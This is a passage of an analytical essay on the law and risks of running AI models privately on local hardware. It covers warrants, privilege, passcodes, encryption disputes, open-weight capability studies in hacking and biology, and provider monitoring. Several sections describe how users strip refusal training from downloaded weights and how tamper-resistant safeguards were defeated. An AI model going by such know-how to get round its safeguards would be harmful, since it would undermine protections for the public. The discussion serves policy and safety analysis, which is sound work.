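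The *Chatrie* majority left the validity of the warrant to a lower court and did not mention chatbots. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson describes the third-party doctrine as "on life support". Suarez and Mieczkowski are more careful in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). They warn lawyers that *Chatrie* is about location and will not protect a chat log by itself. They would combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to read emails held by a provider.

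Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has been less protective. William Fallon, a lawyer, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which it held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, and a prompt usually reveals more than a search does. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers warned that a court might find less privacy where a chatbot relies on plug-ins or agents that give several companies access to the data. The same problem applies to whatever a local model sends out when it searches the web.

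The Stored Communications Act fills some of the gap by limiting what providers may disclose and setting out what the government needs to obtain it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers are the contents of electronic communications under the Act, so investigators need a warrant for them. The digital rights group EFF argues that the Constitution also requires a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

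### Where the laptop still has the advantage

If Pfefferkorn and EFF are right, police need a warrant for Ines's conversations wherever she keeps them. The conversations are still better protected on her laptop, mostly for practical reasons.

The police need a suspect before they can search a laptop, but when conversations are stored on a server, they can start from a conversation and work back to the person. In 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew one suspect only by a username. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), he told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. The warrant sought one account, but Pfefferkorn points out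 that a company that can find one account this way could presumably list everyone who had typed a given prompt. The police could not use that kind of warrant to search a million separate laptops.

The owner of a laptop usually learns about a search, because officers come to her home and take the machine. She can then hire a lawyer to challenge the search. If she uses an AI model hosted by a company, the company can copy her conversations for the police without her knowledge, and a court can order the company not to tell her.

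Deleting a conversation is also more reliable at home. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' chats, including ones they had deleted. The court later scaled back the order, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the parties could still demand what OpenAI had already saved. OpenAI then had to produce millions of conversations, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* observes that most belonged to people with no part in the lawsuit. Ines can erase a file from her own disk and its backups, though doing so to obstruct an investigation would be a crime.

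Lawsuits brought by other people can make a user's conversations public. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and victims, their families and the provincial government later sued OpenAI. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a federal judge in California ordered the publication of the killer's chats over the company's objections. If the killer had used a local model, no provider would have had a copy to publish.

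The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A provider may review conversations on its own initiative and report anything alarming without a judge's approval. No provider can do this with a local model.

Google's response to location warrants shows how much it matters where data is stored. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it can no longer answer those warrants. Local models involve the same trade-off as this change, which protected users more completely than *Chatrie* did a year later but also blocked valid warrants along with invalid ones.

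A device search can also expose conversations with a hosted model, because they are usually readable on the user's device as well. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism suspect who gave police his passcode and let them search his phone. The police found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

### Whether a conversation with a model can be privileged

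A warrant lets investigators seize a conversation, but privilege can stop them from using it. The leading case is *United States v. Heppner*, in which an executive, Bradley Heppner, was charged with defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read them.

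Heppner relied first on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had consulted Claude on his own initiative, not at his lawyers' direction, though Rakoff said this point was harder to decide. Rakoff also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because in his view it covers only what lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare.

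The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public AI tools among the questions the Heppner decision left open. If Heppner had used a local model, only the court's point about confidentiality would clearly no longer apply. He would probably still have lost on attorney-client privilege, because a local model isn't a lawyer any more than Claude is. But Rakoff also refused to treat the documents like confidential notes that a client makes before seeing a lawyer, because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party". Someone who runs a model at home hasn't shared their notes with anyone, so they have a much better case for that comparison.

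Other judges disagree with Rakoff about work product. A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan had protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the magistrate judge's remark that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge followed *Warner* and rejected Rakoff's reasoning. On this view, people lose the protection only if they disclose material to an opponent or make it substantially more likely that an opponent will get it, and typing it into a chatbot does neither.

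Commentators also disagree about the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it. The disagreement resembles the philosophers' dispute over whether a model is more like a notebook or an adviser. The answer matters less for a local model because, even if the model is an interlocutor, no other person or company receives what the user types.

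None of this gives Ines a privilege for her journals. Her conversations about her brother have nothing to do with litigation, and the law has no general privilege for diaries. In *United States v. Kim* in June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records and left him to claim privilege over particular items later. A judge would probably treat a warrant for a laptop the same way.

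### Passcodes and the right to silence

Police who seize a locked laptop may be unable to read it. Their power to make the owner help is limited by the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". The amendment covers only testimony, meaning communication that reveals what someone knows or believes, so it does not stop police from taking a suspect's blood or fingerprints.

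In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of documents that people wrote voluntarily, however incriminating they are. That includes Ines's journals and the poisoner's plans. But handing something over can still be testimony, because the person admits that it exists and that they have it. If the government already knows those facts, the admission is a "foregone conclusion" and the government may still demand the item.

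Courts disagree about how to apply the foregone conclusion exception to passcodes. Some require prosecutors to show only that the suspect knows the code, which they can often prove, and he must then comply. Others also require them to show that they already know what is on the device, which they usually can't do. Some judges think the exception should not apply to passcodes at all, because reciting one discloses the contents of the suspect's mind.

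| Court and case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, *Davis* (2019) | The state may not make a suspect reveal a password, even if it can show that he knows it |
| Massachusetts, *Jones* (2019) | A judge may order a suspect to unlock a phone if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knows the password |
| Indiana, *Seo* (2020) | A suspect may refuse to unlock a phone unless the state already knows what files it will find |
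| New Jersey, *Andrews* (2020) | A judge may order a suspect to disclose passcodes that the state can show he knows |
| Illinois, *Sneed* (2023) | A judge may order a suspect to enter a passcode that the state can show he knows |
| Utah, *Valdez* (2023) | A suspect may refuse to tell police a passcode, and prosecutors may not use the refusal against him |
| Ninth Circuit, *Payne* (2024) | Officers who pressed a parolee's thumb to his phone did not compel testimony |
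| D.C. Circuit, *Brown* (2025) | FBI agents who ordered a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumb did compel testimony |

The Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021, so whether the poisoner has to unlock his laptop may depend on which state he lives in and whether he opens it with a thumbprint. British law is harsher and makes it a crime to refuse a lawful demand for a password, with up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. Ines may not remember her passcode, and a court that jails people until they comply would have to decide whether to believe her.

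These cases weaken the argument that local models are not a worry because police can always get a warrant. A warrant entitles police to read the poisoner's log, but they may not be able to unless they can break in with forensic tools or find his password written down. If they can't, strong encryption gives him in practice nearly the absolute protection that human rights law reserves for unspoken thought.

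### A model that can answer for its owner

Suppose the police have a valid warrant and have unlocked Ines's laptop. Her thirty years of journals would take weeks to read, so a detective asks the model whether she ever considered hiding money from her brother. It is not obvious whether the detective is searching a document or questioning a witness.

Under *Fisher*, the journal entries are documents. If the model only finds and displays entries, it works as an index, and the detective could have found the same pages by reading. The model's own sentences are different because they might include claims Ines never wrote and may never have thought, such as that she "probably" resented her brother and wanted to protect her savings from him.

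Police who question a model of Ines are arguably obtaining testimony, but the Fifth Amendment does not apply if they already have a working copy, because they don't have to compel her to do anything. The argument for treating the answers as testimony draws on *Schmerber v. California* (1966). The Supreme Court held that police could have a doctor take a driver's blood, but it warned that a lie detector test might be different, since it uses the body's reactions to find out what someone knows. A detective who questions the model has much the same aim, but a lie detector test requires Ines to be present. A defender of the extension argument could answer that the model is part of her mind, so questioning it is questioning her. That answer goes too far, because the same reasoning would turn Otto's notebook into testimony and overturn *Fisher*.

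It seems better to treat the entries as documents and the model's inferences about its owner as unreliable opinion. The detective could keep rephrasing his question until he got a damaging answer, and a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine the model about the events, because it has no memories of them. In 2025 a committee on the federal rules of evidence proposed that machine-generated evidence meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. A model's guess about Ines's motives would probably not meet that standard.

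The Fourth Amendment may help her more than the Fifth. A warrant has to describe what the police may look for, so that a search for one kind of evidence does not become a search of everything. A judge who issued a warrant for records of a poisoning could forbid the police to ask the model open-ended questions about its owner's character, or to run it at all.

### The Clipper chip and the San Bernardino iPhone

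Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to preserve their access to encrypted communications. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Each call had to carry a block of data identifying the chip so that investigators could find the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge this block. The chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try forged blocks until one passed. The forger could then use the government's encryption without giving the government access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan had been abandoned by 1996. Over the following years, the United States relaxed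 most of the export rules that Daniel Bernstein had challenged as restrictions on speech.

The dispute returned after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone and the consent of its owner, the county government, but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other iPhones and that other governments would demand it too. The day before the hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. The FBI soon unlocked it and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government can force a company to break its own security.

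In both disputes, engineers objected that nobody knows how to build a means of access that only the police can use. Events since then have supported them. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning seems to avoid this objection because it examines content on the device before it is encrypted and leaves the encryption intact. Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. An iPhone would convert each photo being uploaded to iCloud into a short code that stayed the same if the photo was resized, then compare that code with the codes of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the matching photos, and its staff would check them before making a report. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one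 in a trillion per year.

Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from Apple's operating system and produced pairs of different images with the same code. The design also included a second check on Apple's servers, so this did not defeat it entirely. A more fundamental objection was that the software would search for whatever images were on its list. A government could demand that Apple add a protest poster, and the phone's owner would have no way to tell. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it gave a reason similar to its critics', that scanning for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible.

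In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation allowing authorities to order messaging services to detect child abuse material and attempts to groom children. It would have applied to encrypted services, which could hardly have complied without scanning on users' devices. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Member states' governments argued for two more years before agreeing, in November 2025, on a position that dropped compulsory scanning and allowed companies to continue scanning voluntarily. They still had to negotiate the final text with the Parliament.

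The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require services to use approved technology to find child abuse material in private messages. While the bill was before Parliament, ministers said Ofcom would use this power only once suitable technology existed, but they kept the power in the bill.

### Britain's orders to Apple and *Podchasov v. Russia*

In January 2025 the UK government also secretly ordered Apple to ensure it could supply data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The Washington Post reported that the order covered users worldwide. In February Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain, and it challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain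 had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the government had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

The dispute affects people who run models at home. If Ines lived in Britain and backed up her journals to iCloud, she could no longer turn on the setting that keeps Apple from reading them. Apple could then hand over the backup under a warrant, even though the model had never sent any data to a provider.

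The strongest judicial statement against weakening encryption is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), from the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the order threatened his own messages. The court accepted that a way around the encryption would expose all users, including those who posed no threat, and that criminals could exploit it. It held that the legal duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate and violated the right to respect for private life.

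That right is qualified, so the court did not treat Podchasov's messages as inviolable. It objected to exposing everyone's messages to reach six people, and under its reasoning a state could still search the six suspects' own phones. The judgment binds only Russia, which had already left the Council of Europe, but courts in the remaining member states are likely to take it into account.

### How far encryption is a precedent for local models

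Saved conversations are data, so the encryption precedents apply to them directly. A government that required a way into every encrypted disk would expose Ines's journals to thieves and foreign spies as well as to the police. The arguments against scanning apply almost as well. A scanner on her laptop would be another program attackers could subvert, and a later government could change what it looks for. Scanning would also examine everyone to find a few, which the court condemned in *Podchasov*. Scanners proposed for AI use would have to interpret conversations instead of matching known pictures, so they would probably make mistakes more often than Apple's.

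The comparison with encryption is weaker when the state wants to limit what a model can do. A model might find the mistake in a poisoner's method, whereas encryption can only hide his plan. Restricting dangerous capabilities therefore has a justification that restricting encryption never had, and it can be done without weakening anyone's security in the way that the Clipper chip or a decryption order would.

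Supporters of open weights can reply that people who lose a tool may also lose privacy indirectly, because someone who needs a more capable model than she can download has to send her documents to a company. This counts against broad restrictions, particularly ones that would reach the small models on ordinary laptops. But the harm comes from going without a capability, and a government can weigh that harm against the danger. Weakening encryption is different because it damages the security of people who never wanted to do anything dangerous and gives criminals a new way to attack them.

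The encryption disputes are a precedent for AI models that people have already downloaded, but not for those that only their developers hold. People sometimes cite the disputes as proof that governments cannot control software in general, but Clipper failed partly because anyone could already get strong encryption elsewhere. Suppressing one copy of an encryption program achieves little because a competent programmer can write another from a textbook. The weights of a leading AI model are much harder to reproduce, because producing them takes an enormous amount of computing power, which few organizations have.

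## Evidence that private local use can be dangerous

A poisoner's use of a local model is a reason to restrict models only if the model helps him do something he could not otherwise do. People who are concerned argue that it soon will. Companies filter and monitor the use of their most capable models, but within months another developer usually publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, and nobody can recall a published file. If such a model gave one determined person the skill of a trained chemist or virologist, he could kill a great many people without any company seeing his questions. There is good evidence that open-weight models catch up quickly and that they can help with hacking, but the evidence that they help people make weapons is weaker and more mixed.

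### How soon open-weight models catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, so Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier.

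Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

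If a hosted model has a hazardous ability today, people with large enough computers can expect to run a model with a similar ability offline in roughly three to ten months. Defenders may get more warning, because laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes.

Averages are a poor guide to sudden jumps, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer, declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. By October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that GLM-5.3 had done so, as he recalls in Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

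### What open-weight models can do in a cyberattack

AISI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 70 short hacking tasks that ranged from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, stalling at around the eleventh step. A run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

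The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model achieved 21.4% of the possible steps towards a working attack, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

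Researchers have since used GLM-5.3 for something closer to a real attack. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, and anyone can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. In the example Lambert describes, the attacker could copy files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a website. This is good evidence that an unmonitored model can do work that used to require a specialist.

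### What models know about weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in AISI's chemistry and biology tests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, AI agents have also beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not measure accuracy, however, so some of those answers may have been wrong.

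Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained one version to be as capable as possible at biological threats and another at hacking. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

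OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. Reflection, an American developer, uses the same kind of comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report rates Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, as a "Limited" risk because Beam does not materially add to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

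This standard is fair for judging one developer, whose restraint would withhold little from the poisoner. It works badly for a whole industry, because a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach any level of danger even if every release passed the test.

### How much models help a novice

A model can contain a lot of information about poisons without being much more useful than a search engine. Researchers measure the difference, called uplift, by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do.

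The largest uplift comes from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so a more skilful user might have got more out of them.

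Planning an attack is a harder test. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 people, most of whom had taken a course or two in a relevant science. Each person received an imaginary attacker's life story, a target and a budget, and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used only a search engine, some used the model, and others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

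Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical results are the most relevant to the poisoner, and they show why knowledge is a poor measure of danger. Experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases, but the science in plans written with the model was not materially better than in plans written with a search engine. Users who revised a chemical plan with the model improved its practical side. These results don't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

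In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with or without models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks, the participants tried to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher and had to choose their own materials. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

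With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and their success rate at growing cells was 69%, compared with 55% in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand.

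The three studies suggest that models help most with problems on a screen and least with laboratory work. But all three tested people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are many more people with that education than trained weapons scientists.

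None of these researchers gave people a model on a laptop. Their results are still relevant to local use, because a server can now run open-weight models considerably stronger than the mid-2025 models used in the laboratory trial. If the trend that Epoch AI found in 2025 has continued, models that run on a good home computer may now roughly match those in the trial. The modest help that Hong and colleagues measured is therefore a reasonable guess at what such a computer could offer a novice in a laboratory today, although a smaller model may be weaker in biology than its general scores suggest.

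### Making safeguards last

People who download a model's weights can often easily remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal rates apply only to the unaltered model. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That rate is useful for predicting how the model would respond to a curious teenager, but much less useful for predicting what a would-be poisoner could get from it after removing the training. Amazon used extra training and a stronger moderation system to bring its model back below the thresholds for radiological uplift. If Amazon had published the weights, users could have undone the training and run the model without the moderation system.

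*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) described a safeguard that withstood a wide range of attempts to restore a model's dangerous knowledge. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) showed that small changes to those attempts could defeat it. Other safeguards can also look durable only because their developers did not attack them hard enough.

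Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before they trained models of about 7 billion parameters. The models did as well as others on unrelated tasks, and the filtering withstood far more tampering than earlier safeguards had. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker who already had the right documents could get help with them. The method is also less suited to preventing hacking, because hacking and ordinary programming require so many of the same skills.

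Developers have been slow to filter training data to prevent particular harms. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but left filtering aimed at particular harms to later models.

### Harms on record

Sexual images of children are the best-documented harm from local models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, studied a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg did this on his laptop. An image generator that can make such images can run on an ordinary gaming computer, so offenders do not need anything close to the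 most capable models.

The record on criminal software is less clear. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known ransomware to use a language model. It used gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop, to write malicious scripts as it ran. Researchers at New York University later said it was their prototype. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials had found real malware that they linked to Russian military hackers. It got its commands from an open-weight Chinese model through an online service, so this was not local use. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could rent in 2023, was also reportedly built on an open-weight model and hosted by its sellers.

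There seems to be no published count of how often investigators could tell that an offender had used a local model. Investigators found the image generator in Anderegg's case by searching his laptop, and in the two malware cases the code showed which model it called. A picture or a phishing email on its own rarely reveals where its maker ran the model, but a company that hosts a model can search its logs and report what it finds. The known cases therefore probably understate local use compared with hosted use.

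### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics argue that a lack of information seldom stops people from killing. A poisoner also needs ingredients, equipment and practice, which a downloaded file cannot supply. The laboratory trial supports this view, and so does the chance police have to catch a poisoner when he buys supplies. But advice can replace some practice. An expert can save a novice much trial and error by explaining why a first attempt failed, and models are getting better at giving such explanations.

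Ordinary criminals may not need AI to find new flaws, because flaws that are years old already work well enough for them. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that attackers use AI to polish phishing messages and copy websites, but that he had seen little evidence that they often use it to discover new flaws. This applies to criminals who want easy money, and it is less reassuring about someone who wants to shut down a particular hospital.

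Hosted models are stronger, and people misuse them too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in late 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign conducted almost entirely by AI, and the spies used Anthropic's own hosted model. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also found it easy to get sensitive biological information from hosted models despite their safeguards. So a ban on local models would still leave the poisoner with hosted ones, though these are riskier for him because a company can improve its filters, close his account or tell the police.

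Defenders also gain from open-weight models, which they can use to find software flaws before criminals do. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April.

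Then, in what people called Black October, a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software strained the teams who respond to attacks. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies learn to fix software much faster, though he thinks it suits people who, like him, already expected difficulties. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because developers can repair a flaw once someone reports it.

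The argument about defenders depends on how quickly they can act. A software company can release a fix in days, though the Firefox attacks show that even a short delay can matter. Nobody can update human bodies that way, so the argument is a good reason to tolerate some risk from hacking but a weak reason to tolerate the same risk from biology, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the dispute over open weights.

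### Laptops and servers

The freedom-of-thought argument is strongest for people like Ines, who use small models on their own machines. Most of the worrying test results come from models that no laptop can run. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors.

| | Laptop with 16 GB of memory | Home computer with a top graphics card | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemma 4 12B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
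| Likely delay behind the best public closed models | More than a year | Up to a year | About three months, but six to seven for hacking |
| Main known danger | Abuse images, simple malicious code | The same, made faster and better | Attacks on current software, expert answers about biology |

The table makes the separation look neater than it is. Small models are enough to produce abuse images, which are a serious harm, so a law aimed only at large models would do nothing about them. The poisoner can also rent a server by the hour. The rental company controls the hardware and knows who is paying, so this isn't strictly local use, but the company may never look at what he types. Rented servers deserve more attention in arguments about laptops because they are the cheapest way for one person to use the most dangerous open-weight models.

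The separation is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. If this holds for hacking, a gaming computer could match Mythos Preview by about spring 2027, and a laptop could do so later. A government that exempted small models because they are weak would soon have to reconsider.

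It may take longer in practice. The finding comes from general benchmarks, which reward reasoning more than rare facts, and a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. Small models may therefore lag further behind in biology, where obscure details matter, than in programming. A long cyberattack also requires a model to read and write an enormous amount of text, which is slow on a laptop. But a small model can look up facts it lacks if it has documents to search, as Ines's model does with her journals.

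The model Ines already has will not become more dangerous as newer ones improve, so that trend is no reason to take it away. But if 12-billion-parameter models eventually give a poisoner real help, a limit based on what models can do would apply to them too, and Ines could no longer rely on her computer's small size to exempt her next model.

Filtering the training data might preserve the separation for longer, at least in biology. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small enough to run on her laptop, and she would lose nothing if her model's developer had left out papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. But the poisoner could still download a model whose developer had left them in.

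## Ways of monitoring local use and whether they are proportionate

Premise 5 of the extension argument is that a state needs a strong justification for watching or restricting people's private work with a model. European courts, and many others, would test that justification for proportionality. The government would have to show that the measure serves a legitimate aim, is suited to that aim, and does more good than harm to the people affected, and that no less intrusive measure would work. Preventing a mass poisoning is a legitimate aim. Whether a measure passes the other three tests depends on what it would reveal and how much it would add to the powers that companies and police already have.

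### How companies watch hosted conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent users. Software checks conversations and behaviour for signs of misuse, partly by comparing uploaded files with lists of known illegal ones and partly by analysing what people write. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

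The best-documented case is the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software detected the suspect's account in June 2025. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) adds that her conversations described gun violence and that about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided not to, and the company banned her. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. According to MobileSyrup, the company had also warned that reporting too many users could distress young people and invade their privacy.

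The software correctly flagged one account among hundreds of millions eight months before the attack, but the people who read the conversations misjudged them. No one can know whether calling the police would have prevented the killings, but the case shows that reading what someone has typed may not be enough to tell what she will do.

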